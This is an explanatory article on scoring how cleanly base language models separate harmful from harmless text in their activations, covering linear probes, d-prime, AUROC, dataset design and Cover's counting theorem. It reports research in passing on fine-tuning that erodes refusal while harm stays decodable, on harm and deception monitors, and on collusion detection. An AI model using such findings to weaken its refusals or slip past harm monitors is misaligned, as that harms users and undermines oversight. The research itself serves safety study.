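# Measuring how cleanly a base model separates harmful content in its activations

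## What it means for a model to separate harmful content

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which usually differ between a request for a bread recipe and a request for bomb-making instructions. Separability is how well the activations of harmful texts can be distinguished from those of harmless texts, as measured by a specified score. The score shows something about what the network has learned from its training text. A model's score before it is trained to behave safely might also predict how well that training will go.

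Developers build these models in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about picking locks, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of a made-up forum thread. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. It then uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, on 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety.

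Post-training is small compared with pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes it as using a comparatively small dataset and a limited budget, and as often changing the network's weights only modestly. If so, much of what a finished assistant computes about a harmful request may already be present in the base model, which is a reason to look for it there.

### Activations and directions

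Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the stack as built around a shared channel, the residual stream. For each token, the stream begins as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for that token alone. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Part of each layer, the attention module, carries information from other tokens, so after ten layers the vector at the word "bank" reflects whether the sentence so far has been about rivers or loans. Most studies in this field use "the activations at layer ten" to mean this running total. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each vector holds 2,304 numbers.

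A vector of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and texts with similar content tend to lie near one another in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats. Inputs about different cats all lie far along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so they form a cluster. A concept direction for harm would be one along which harmful texts consistently lie farther than harmless texts.

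The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. It holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and harmful behaviour among the concepts for which researchers have reported linear directions, though the result for harmful behaviour came from Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been through post-training. Days of the week are a counterexample because they lie on a circle. Barez and colleagues caution that even when a direction works for a concept, it may not be the network's only representation of that concept, or a complete one.

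Researchers usually look for a direction by fitting a probe. They run labelled texts through the model, record the activations, and train a small separate classifier to predict each text's label from its activations, without changing the model itself. A linear probe multiplies each activation value by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier of this kind told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

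Steering changes the activations instead of just reading them. The experimenter adds some amount of a direction while the model generates text, then compares the output with what the model would have written without the change. In the best-known case, researchers turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats steering as a stronger causal test than readout alone, because information that a probe can read may have no effect on the output.

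### The alignability hypothesis

Hardly anyone uses base models directly, so how distinctly they represent harm matters mainly because it may affect how well post-training or steering works on them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that if a base model has built a better concept of toxicity, it should be "easier to influence it towards being less toxic". The paper calls this property alignability, meaning how far a fixed post-training or steering method improves a given base model's behaviour. If this is right, when two base models go through the same procedure, the one with the more distinct representation of harm should come out better behaved. The paper's own evidence for this hypothesis comes from small models pretrained with varying shares of toxic forum text.

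Li and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that alignment methods leave the mechanisms for producing toxic text in place and only bypass them. Bypassing them should require an internal signal for when to do so. Post-training can use that signal if pretraining has already produced a clean one, but if it is mixed up with the signals for unrelated concepts, changing it strongly will damage other abilities.

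Some evidence suggests that what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models that had seen more favourable writing about AI during pretraining stayed better aligned than the baselines after identical post-training. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2-2B before and after instruction tuning. It measured the cosine between a direction for noticing made-up entities and a direction for refusing, where 1 means that the directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.1197 in one version and 0.1200 in the other. This is weaker support, because neither direction was about harm and both came from the weights that turn the final vector into words. The match shows that tuning hardly changed those weights, but it doesn't show whether the activations changed.

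A large experiment on chat models gives evidence for the other side. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took eight models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them further on harmless data, such as general instructions and school mathematics, to produce 138 variants. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 variants, and one variant complied with 91.7% of them. Yet in every variant, a probe fitted on the original model and applied unchanged at the last token of the request separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the original.

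So a model can fully represent the distinction between harmful and harmless content and still fail to act on it. This shows that a distinct representation isn't enough for safe behaviour, but it doesn't count against the alignability hypothesis, which concerns how readily a base model acquires safe behaviour. Confounding is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. A base model that represents harm more distinctly may simply be a larger or better-trained model that represents everything more distinctly, and it might respond better to post-training for that reason alone.

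### Four claims under one word

Part of the difficulty is that "separable" covers four claims which can come apart:

- a classifier can recover the label from the activations;
- the two classes lie far apart relative to their spread;
- the concept shares its direction with few others;
- the model uses the direction to produce its behaviour.

A classifier can separate harmful texts from harmless ones perfectly even when the two classes are close together relative to their spread. For example, if each text is a dot on a sheet of paper, 100 harmful texts might lie above a straight line and 100 harmless ones below it, so a classifier using the line as its boundary labels every text correctly. On each side, 95 dots are 1 millimetre from the line and the other five are 100 millimetres from it. The class averages are then about 12 millimetres apart, while the standard deviation within each class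 is about 22 millimetres.

Now suppose that texts also vary from polite to rude along the same up-and-down direction. Pushing a dot towards "harmful" then also pushes it towards "rude". Finally, suppose that the later layers of the network respond only to a dot's left-right position. Moving dots up or down would then not change the output.

**Recovering the label** is the least demanding of the four claims. A flat boundary in 2,304 dimensions can split up to 2,305 points into any two groups, unless the points are unusually aligned, so a probe could sort two thousand training texts perfectly even if their labels were random. Testing the probe on new texts addresses this problem, and control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, further check what it can memorise. But having more dimensions also helps a probe classify new texts. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites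 the older result that enough random features make arbitrarily complex targets linearly recoverable.

A probe that separates harmful from harmless text may be responding to something other than harm. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Decodability is weak if the probe succeeds on new examples from the same source, and strong if the same probe still succeeds after the experimenters alter the inputs so that the right answer changes. A harm probe that in effect responds to the word "bomb" could do well on the weak test but would fail the strong one if the experimenters changed a question about bombs to one about bath bombs.

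**Distance relative to spread** can fall sharply while the label stays recoverable, as Cao and colleagues found in model variants with weakened refusal. They read activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed string of markers that hands the turn to the assistant. At the template token, the distance between the classes divided by their spread (d-prime) fell to a median of 0.38 of its original value. The AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, never went below 0.981. Harmful requests still largely scored above harmless ones, but many had moved towards the harmless side, and at the original cut-off the probe now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The AUROC doesn't reflect most of this change because it is already near its maximum when the classes are well separated. For two bell curves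 of equal width five standard deviations apart, it is 0.9998.

**Low overlap with other concepts' directions** matters most to someone who wants to intervene. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists it as one of several progressively stronger meanings of "represented by a direction". If feature directions are at right angles, changing one leaves the others unchanged. The paper also notes that the angles are rarely perfect in practice. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), which would make some overlap unavoidable.

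Li and colleagues measure the overlap as entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between one concept's direction and any other's. In a toy transformer that stores twelve features in four dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.43 however the features are arranged. Features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell towards that of the others as the experimenters added more examples. Harm may be a rare feature in this sense in real models, which is a guess, but a reasonable one where developers have heavily filtered the pretraining text.

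**Use by the model** is a separate claim that reading activations alone cannot establish. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which a probe can test, from using it, which requires an intervention to test. Harding made a similar distinction in 2023, in criteria that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

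A model's activations can carry a distinction that the model makes little use of. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2-2B, Galeone and colleagues found that a probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones (the capital of "Norlandia") from layer 5 onwards. When they added the difference between the two classes' average activations to the residual stream, the model refused less and made up more. Shafran and Geva (2026) likewise report in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that linear probes often capture directions with little causal effect across four model families.

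It isn't obvious what it would mean for a base model to use a harm direction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, and the task of a base model is to continue text. The model might rely heavily on a harm direction to predict the next line of a crime novel. That would fully count as use, but it would be weak evidence of whether the same direction will later serve for refusing.

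### What a score has to specify

Lee and colleagues argue that we can say whether a model represents a feature linearly only after specifying the model, the place in the network, the feature and the dataset. For example, they discuss a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Probes trained to identify black and white stones from its activations reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to identify "my" and "your" stones reached 99%, although both labelings describe the same board. "Harmful" is at least as ambiguous, since it can mean abusive language or a calmly worded request for a poison, and a base model could rank high on one and low on the other.

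The token position at which activations are read can matter as much as the choice of texts. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning eroded the distinction between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the chat template but not at the last token of the request, so if they had read only one position, their conclusion would have depended on which one. With base models, there are fewer positions to choose from and the choice is less settled, because a model without chat training has no natural counterpart to the template's last token.

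AUROC is a poor statistic for ranking the original chat models in that study, because they all had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at the request and the differences between them would be mostly noise. The statistic also depends on how the probe is fitted. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation (the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small), the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unequal classes and the split between training and test texts among the choices that probes are sensitive to.

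Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a floor, such as the score of the same probe on a network with random weights, and preferably a ceiling too. These reference points are especially important when comparing models of different widths. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) trained probes to tell positive from negative emotion and found higher accuracy in models with more dimensions, with an obvious break at around 2,000. The wider models may represent emotion better, or the extra dimensions may just make the classes easier for a probe to separate. The raw accuracies are consistent with both explanations.

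Someone else could check a claim like the following, in which the figures are invented. On a published set of 600 requests, with activations read at the last token of each request and two thirds of the way up the network, base model A has a d-prime of 5 and base model B has a d-prime of 3, while copies of both with random weights stay below 1. B might have the higher d-prime on other requests or at another layer.

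## Choosing the texts, the labels and the point of reading

Before computing a score, a researcher must decide which texts count as harmful, whether to treat harm as one concept or several, and at which token to read the activations. These decisions can matter more than the choice of model. The probes that Cao and colleagues fitted on chat models were almost perfect on requests from the datasets used to train them, but their AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 on requests from other datasets.

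### What "harmful" refers to

Most studies use harmful requests, often from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of requests that a safe assistant should refuse. The label describes what an answer would help someone do, so the wording of a harmful request can be quite mild. One harmful request in Cao and colleagues' set is for a list of good tools for scraping email addresses.

Toxic speech datasets label the text itself. For ToxiGen, a language model wrote statements about minority groups and people judged which were toxic. Jigsaw is a similar collection of online comments. Li and colleagues used both to probe base models with about a billion parameters and found that toxic forum text improves the representation. Because both datasets contain toxic speech, this finding applies to abusive language and may not carry over to harmful requests.

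A third option is to have a model grade ordinary web pages. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell safe passages from unsafe ones. The passages came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and the labels came from GPT-4o-mini's safety scores. A probe's score on these labels measures its agreement with the grader. If GPT-4o-mini marks a newspaper report about a poisoning as unsafe, the probe has to learn to do the same.

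Web passages suit a base model better than chat requests because they are the kind of text it learned to continue. A passage also indicates what kind of document it belongs to, whereas a bare question could begin many kinds, and the activations have to cover all of them. A low score on bare requests could therefore reflect uncertainty about the kind of document, even if the model represents harm well. However, safety training mostly concerns requests, so a score on requests is closer to the behaviour that people want to forecast. It is probably best to score passages and requests separately and report both.

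Whatever the label, both classes should come from the same source. Researchers often take harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using only word frequencies separates these two sets with an AUROC of 0.992, so activations could hardly separate them better. They therefore drew both classes from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the word classifier's score fell to about 0.84. They labeled a prompt harmful if its recorded answers were at least moderately unsafe and harmless if all of them were safe, so "harmful" here means something like "likely to draw an unsafe answer".

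Matching the lengths of the texts doesn't solve the problem. Cao and colleagues selected 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts, and the AUROC stayed at 0.999 or above. They attribute part of their near-perfect scores to the two classes coming from different datasets.

### One concept or many

Using a single label for harm assumes that the model represents something common to hate speech, fraud and weapons. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) divides harm into 55 subconcepts, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. For each one, it trains a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts. The probes take as input what the attention modules add to the residual stream at every token.

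The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data. Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. If each subconcept lay only along its probe's direction, the new probes should have done little better than guessing, but they averaged about 87%. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, both averages were about 89%.

This test can't establish that each kind of harm occupies several directions. Removing a direction *w* replaces each activation vector *x* with *x* − (*x*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*. If Δ is the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activations, the difference after removal is Δ − (Δ·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*. This is zero only when *w* is parallel to Δ. A trained probe's weights usually aren't parallel to Δ, because training gives more weight to directions that vary little within each class. Part of the original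 difference therefore remains, and the second probe can detect it even if the model represents only one concept.

The 55 directions were also nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weight vectors. This could reflect a general concept of harm, but it could also come from the choice of data. Every harmful set came from the same dataset, and the harmless prompts always came from Alpaca, so any difference in style between the two would show up in all 55 probes. When Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity, the groups didn't match the broader categories of harm. When they combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores and tested them on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems, accuracy averaged only 65%.

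The sets were also small. A tenth of the data was held out for testing, which is two prompts per probe if the split kept each prompt's tokens together. If it didn't, the test set included tokens from prompts used to train the probe.

A more direct check on using a single label for harm is to fit a probe on some kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech, and test it on others, such as weapons. If the score stays high when the harmful and harmless texts come from the same source, the kinds of harm probably share a direction.

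### Which token to read

In these models, the vector at each token can contain information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector at the first word of a request contains almost no information about the rest. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of reading the activations in five chat models, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts matched by token count. It measured d-prime along a direction fitted to each model. The table gives the range of d-prime values across the five models, each at its best layer.

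| Where they read | d-prime |
|---|---|
| First token | 0.20–0.26 |
| Mean over all tokens | 1.98–4.63 |
| Last token | 2.78–7.35 |

The classes separate best at the last token. In these chat-formatted prompts, that token is the end of the template, just before the answer begins, so a high score there may partly reflect preparation to refuse.

In a base model, the last token is just the end of the text, and in a long passage its activations may mostly reflect the final sentence. Averaging over all tokens avoids this but includes words that come before anything harmful appears. Treating every token as a separate example, as Shah and colleagues did, gives harmless words the label of the prompt around them. One of their weapons probes gave the word "the" a harm score of 0.94 out of 1.

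### Harmfulness and refusal

Two positions a few tokens apart can carry different information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template. If the model refuses all the harmful requests and no others, nobody can tell whether a probe has found harm or refusal, so they looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the end of the template.

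The difference between the class averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between them is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. The model normally answers "No", and it still did when they added the refusal direction, but adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly".

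The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only encouraged refusal wouldn't produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker. In a discussion under the researchers' online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the direction mainly promotes words with a sense of refusal. If so, it would push the model towards "No" however the model judged the cake, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that its judgement stayed the same.

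Cao and colleagues' probes showed a similar pattern on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful and that chat models tend to refuse. The probe at the end of the template flagged 47–83% of these as harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1–6%. But the request probe caught only 27–51% of the harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets, compared with 97–99% for the template probe. The request probe seems to follow content more closely, but its cut-off doesn't transfer well to new texts.

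The difference between the two directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) found that in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and became less similar in the late layers.

A base model has no chat template, and it also seems to lack most of the refusal side of this distinction. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Probes for harm did not improve systematically after post-training. The study measured refusal by how much more each module favoured refusal words over compliant ones when a request was harmful. This measure rose after post-training in all 18 pairs for the MLP modules, which process each token separately. In the base models, these modules promoted refusal words 1.10 times as much as unrelated control words, compared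 with 4.20 times after post-training.

Weng and colleagues read activations at the end of the input in base models and at the end of the template in tuned models, so their main comparison mixes the effects of training and position. Lee and colleagues avoided this in *Refusal Localizes* by giving three base models and their aligned versions exactly the same tokens, including the template. The base models had AUROCs of 0.907–0.944 and the aligned models 0.946–0.976, so most of the separation was present before post-training. The aligned models' small lead could come from better recognition of harm, a refusal signal at the end of the template, or the base models' unfamiliarity with chat markers.

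Some base models refuse harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15–48% on harmful queries for models that had only been pretrained. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found substantial refusal in Qwen base models and suggests that their pretraining data contained examples relevant to alignment. Before calling a direction in such a model "harmfulness", a researcher should sample the model's continuations and count the refusals. If the model refuses often, the harmful requests it complies with should still score as harmful along that direction.

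### A worked text set

One possible design for comparing base models uses 600 texts in 150 families, with 15 families for each of ten topics, such as fraud, weapons and burglary. Each family starts from one situation and contains four texts: a harmful and a harmless web passage, and a harmful and a harmless request. In a family about locks, the requests might be "How do I open my neighbour's door without a key?" and "How do I open my own door without a key?" The passages might be two forum posts, one by a burglar and one by a locksmith.

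Within each family, the harmful and harmless versions should be alike in everything except the harm:

| Feature | Rule | What a probe could learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Each topic has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts | Any mention of weapons is harmful |
| Length | Word counts within a pair differ by at most 10% | Short texts are harmful |
| Source | Both texts in a pair come from the same website or writer | One dataset's style is harmful |
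| Grammatical form | Questions go with questions and commands with commands | Commands are harmful |

It is better to match texts by word count than by token count, because different models split the same text into different tokens. All texts of the same type should end with the same punctuation mark, so that their last tokens are comparable. The researcher can then read the activations at the last token and their mean over all tokens, and should choose one as the main measure before seeing any results.

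All four texts in a family, along with any paraphrases or translations, must go in the same set, either training or test. If one paraphrase of the burglar's post is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can succeed just by recognising the post, which inflates the score. Separating a harmful text from its harmless partner can lower the score, because a probe trained on the burglar's post without the locksmith's may label any mention of locks as harmful. Li and colleagues split the ToxiGen statements at random, four to one. Many of these statements are variations on the same themes, so near-duplicates may have raised the reported accuracies, though this would affect all the models they compared.

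The researcher divides each topic's families into five groups of three, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, repeating this until every group has been tested. That gives test scores for 150 harmful and 150 harmless passages. If the AUROC is 0.90, its standard error is about 0.02, assuming the texts are independent. The aligned models in *Refusal Localizes* scored only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than their base versions, so a set of this size could easily miss a real difference between two base models. Comparing the models text by text or adding families would help. Adding paraphrases to existing families would help much less, because they provide little new information. A further run should leave out whole topics during training, to test whether the probe has learned something that the different kinds of harm share.

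## Scoring with a linear probe

Researchers usually score a base model on such a text set by fitting a linear probe to its activations and testing how well the probe labels texts it wasn't fitted on. Fitting takes seconds, but the score depends on choices that papers often mention only in an appendix.

### Fitting the probe

Suppose the model's vectors have 2,048 numbers each and the researcher reads one vector per text. The procedure then has six steps:

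1. Run every text through the model and save the vector at the chosen layer and token. The result is a table with one row per text and 2,048 columns.
2. Set aside the test texts, keeping each family of related texts together.
3. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Compute both from the training texts alone and apply them to the test texts unchanged.
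4. Fit probes with several strengths of regularisation, and choose the strength that works best on validation texts held back from the training set.
5. Refit the probe on all the training texts with that strength.
6. Score the test texts once.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) fit harm probes to instruction-tuned models. They choose the strength and the layer by five-fold cross-validation, using each fifth of the training set once for validation.

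Scoring the test texts only once matters because the best of many scores is usually too high. Suppose that probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 100 texts, each measured accuracy will typically be off by about 3 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 96%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the overestimate is smaller in practice. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in a model's context, chooses the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC and then refits the probe on every example. This is a sensible way to get a probe for later use, but the chosen layer's score slightly overstates how good the probe is.

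Most researchers fit the probe by logistic regression, which turns a text's activations *x* into a probability *p* that the text is harmful:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Here *w* holds one weight per column and *b* is a constant. The sum *w*·*x* + *b* is the text's score. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

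*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + λ (*w*·*w*)

where the sum runs over the *n* training texts, and *y* is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The first part is the log loss, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part is the regularisation penalty, and λ sets its strength. Some software asks for *C*, which is an inverse measure of strength, so a large *C* means a weak penalty.

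A linear support vector machine also computes a weighted sum, but its training finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, while penalizing texts that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. It doesn't produce probabilities, so computing a log loss takes an extra step. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) fitted this kind of probe with default settings to base and chat models from five families. They used 500 texts and held out 30% for testing. Accuracy passed 95% within the first several layers and was about the same in base and chat models.

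### Fitted probes and the difference of means

A simpler probe uses the difference between the class averages as its direction, so it needs no fitting and has no penalty to tune. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the cut-off halfway between the two projected averages.

A linear probe and the difference of means can give very different scores. Suppose that harmful texts average 4 units higher than harmless ones on each of two measurements. Within each class, the measurements follow independent bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 8 on the second. The difference of means weights both equally, so noise in the second measurement limits its accuracy to about 69%. A well-fitted probe gives the first measurement 64 times as much weight and reaches about 98%. Standardising the measurements first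 would raise the difference of means to about 97%, but it would help much less if the noise were correlated across many measurements, as it often is in activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* makes the general point that a fitted direction can separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide.

A fitted probe must estimate 2,048 weights from perhaps a few hundred texts, and the penalty strength λ determines how far it can depart from the difference of means. When λ is very large, the weights are tiny and every probability is close to 50%. If the classes are equal in size, the log loss then pushes *w* in the direction of the difference of means. The penalty only shrinks *w*, so the fitted probe points in the same direction. A paper that reports "logistic regression" without λ therefore doesn't make clear which of two quite different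 probes it used. Reporting both scores is useful because a large gap between them means that much of the separation depends on how the noise is spread across directions.

### What accuracy, AUROC and log loss hide

Accuracy is the share of test texts that fall on the correct side of the cut-off, normally a score of 0. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it needs no cut-off. Held-out log loss is the first part of *L*, computed on the test texts.

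For example, suppose a probe gives every harmful text a score of 2 and every harmless text a score of −2. On texts from a new source, all the scores fall by 3, to −1 and −5:

| Measure | Original source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log loss | 0.13 | 0.66 |

At the old cut-off, the probe now misses every harmful text, so an alarm with that cut-off fixed would fail completely. The probe's log loss is only slightly below the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. AUROC is unchanged because every harmful text still scores higher than every harmless one, and moving the cut-off would restore perfect accuracy. AUROC is therefore the better guide to whether the base model still represents the distinction.

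Any probe catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall, so Mishra and colleagues matched false alarms when comparing a probe with a model's own refusals. They reset the probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. A base model has few refusals to match, but a researcher can fix the false-alarm rate at, say, 5% for every model and compare how many harmful prompts each probe catches.

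Accuracy also ignores how far a text is from the boundary, so a score of 0.1 counts the same as a score of 10. Log loss takes this distance into account, which makes it useful for breaking ties. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) used log loss to choose among a probe's settings when every setting reached the maximum AUROC.

Log loss mixes separation with calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the actual error rate. A probe can rank texts perfectly and still have a poor log loss because it is overconfident or because its scores have shifted. A few errors can also dominate the average. If one harmful text among 200 scores −10, it adds 0.05 to the average. A researcher comparing base models by log loss should use validation log loss to choose the penalty λ separately for each model. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly reflect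 how well the penalty suits each model.

### Cover's result and the width of the model

Perfect accuracy on the training texts means very little when the vectors are long. This follows from a formula that counts the ways a flat boundary can split a set of points. Several mathematicians had proved it before Cover (1964) gave a new proof in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* and used the formula to calculate how many patterns a linear classifier can store.

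The formula assumes general position, which in a plane means that no three points lie on a line. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

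*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if a boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, because a small shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways equals the count for the old points in *d* − 1 dimensions. Adding this to the count for the old points in *d* dimensions gives the total for the larger set, and repeating the step gives the formula.

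If *N* is at most *d* + 1, the formula gives 2 to the power *N*, which is every possible labelling. A probe in 2,048 dimensions can therefore fit 1,000 training texts perfectly even if their labels are random. The share of labellings the probe can fit stays close to 100% well beyond 2,049 texts, then falls sharply. It is more than 99.9% at 3,900 texts, exactly half at 4,098 (twice the number of adjustable values in the probe), and about one in a thousand at 4,300.

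A probe may be able to separate fewer labellings than this suggests, because activations don't fill the space evenly. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theory to data with low-dimensional structure. It shows that the halfway point, where a probe can separate half of all labellings, depends on the number of dimensions the data span or, if the data consist of several pieces, on the smallest number that any piece spans. If the activations spanned only 300 dimensions, the halfway point would be about 600 texts instead of 4,098. However, real activations probably vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, and a probe with no penalty can exploit tiny variations by giving them huge weights.

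A probe trained on coin-toss labels would score near 50% on held-out texts, because those labels carry no information about new texts. Zhou and colleagues took a different result as proof that their classifiers can't overfit: the classifiers scored close to chance on the embedding layer, before the model had processed the text. But at that layer the last token's vector reflects only the token itself. If many texts end in the same token, their vectors are identical and no classifier could separate them, so the result is weak evidence about overfitting at later layers. Zhou and colleagues also tested on held-out texts, which is a better safeguard against overfitting.

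Regularisation matters because many boundaries fit the training texts perfectly. Cover showed that when training points are few compared with dimensions, the labels alone don't determine a new point's class. With 1,000 texts in 2,048 dimensions, some perfectly fitting boundaries would classify a new text as harmful and others as harmless. Real probes can still classify new texts correctly because texts of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary between the clusters. Cover deliberately left both factors out of his analysis.

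Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable texts never reaches a final set of weights, because larger weights always lower the training loss. The result depends on when the software stops. In the collusion study, AUROC was highest when the researchers stopped one fitting routine after eight iterations, before it had converged. They suggest that stopping early acted as regularisation.

Width also complicates comparisons between base models. A probe on a model with 4,096 dimensions could fit any labelling of 3,000 training texts, while a probe on a model with 1,024 dimensions could fit almost none. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* derives a related limit on how well a linear probe can fit random labels. The limit grows with √(*D*/*N*) for *D* dimensions and *N* texts, so it doubles when *D* quadruples, provided that the features follow a bell curve and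 the weight vectors have the same maximum length.

That study's emotion probes were more accurate on held-out prompts in wider models, so memorisation can't explain the improvement. But wider models also tend to be larger and to have trained on more text. The study compared models from different families and probed only the last layer, so it can't isolate the effect of width.

One partial check is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions, such as the 200 directions along which the training texts vary most, and repeat the comparison. If the wider model's lead disappears, the extra dimensions probably produced it. However, a model might represent harm along a direction with little overall variation, which the reduction would discard.

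### Scores near the ceiling

On many text sets, probes do so well that their scores can't rank models. When *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes on a chat model and tested them on more data from the same source, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets.

The standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* independent texts is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 98% on 200 texts, this is √(0.98 × 0.02/200), or about one percentage point, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 95% to 99%.

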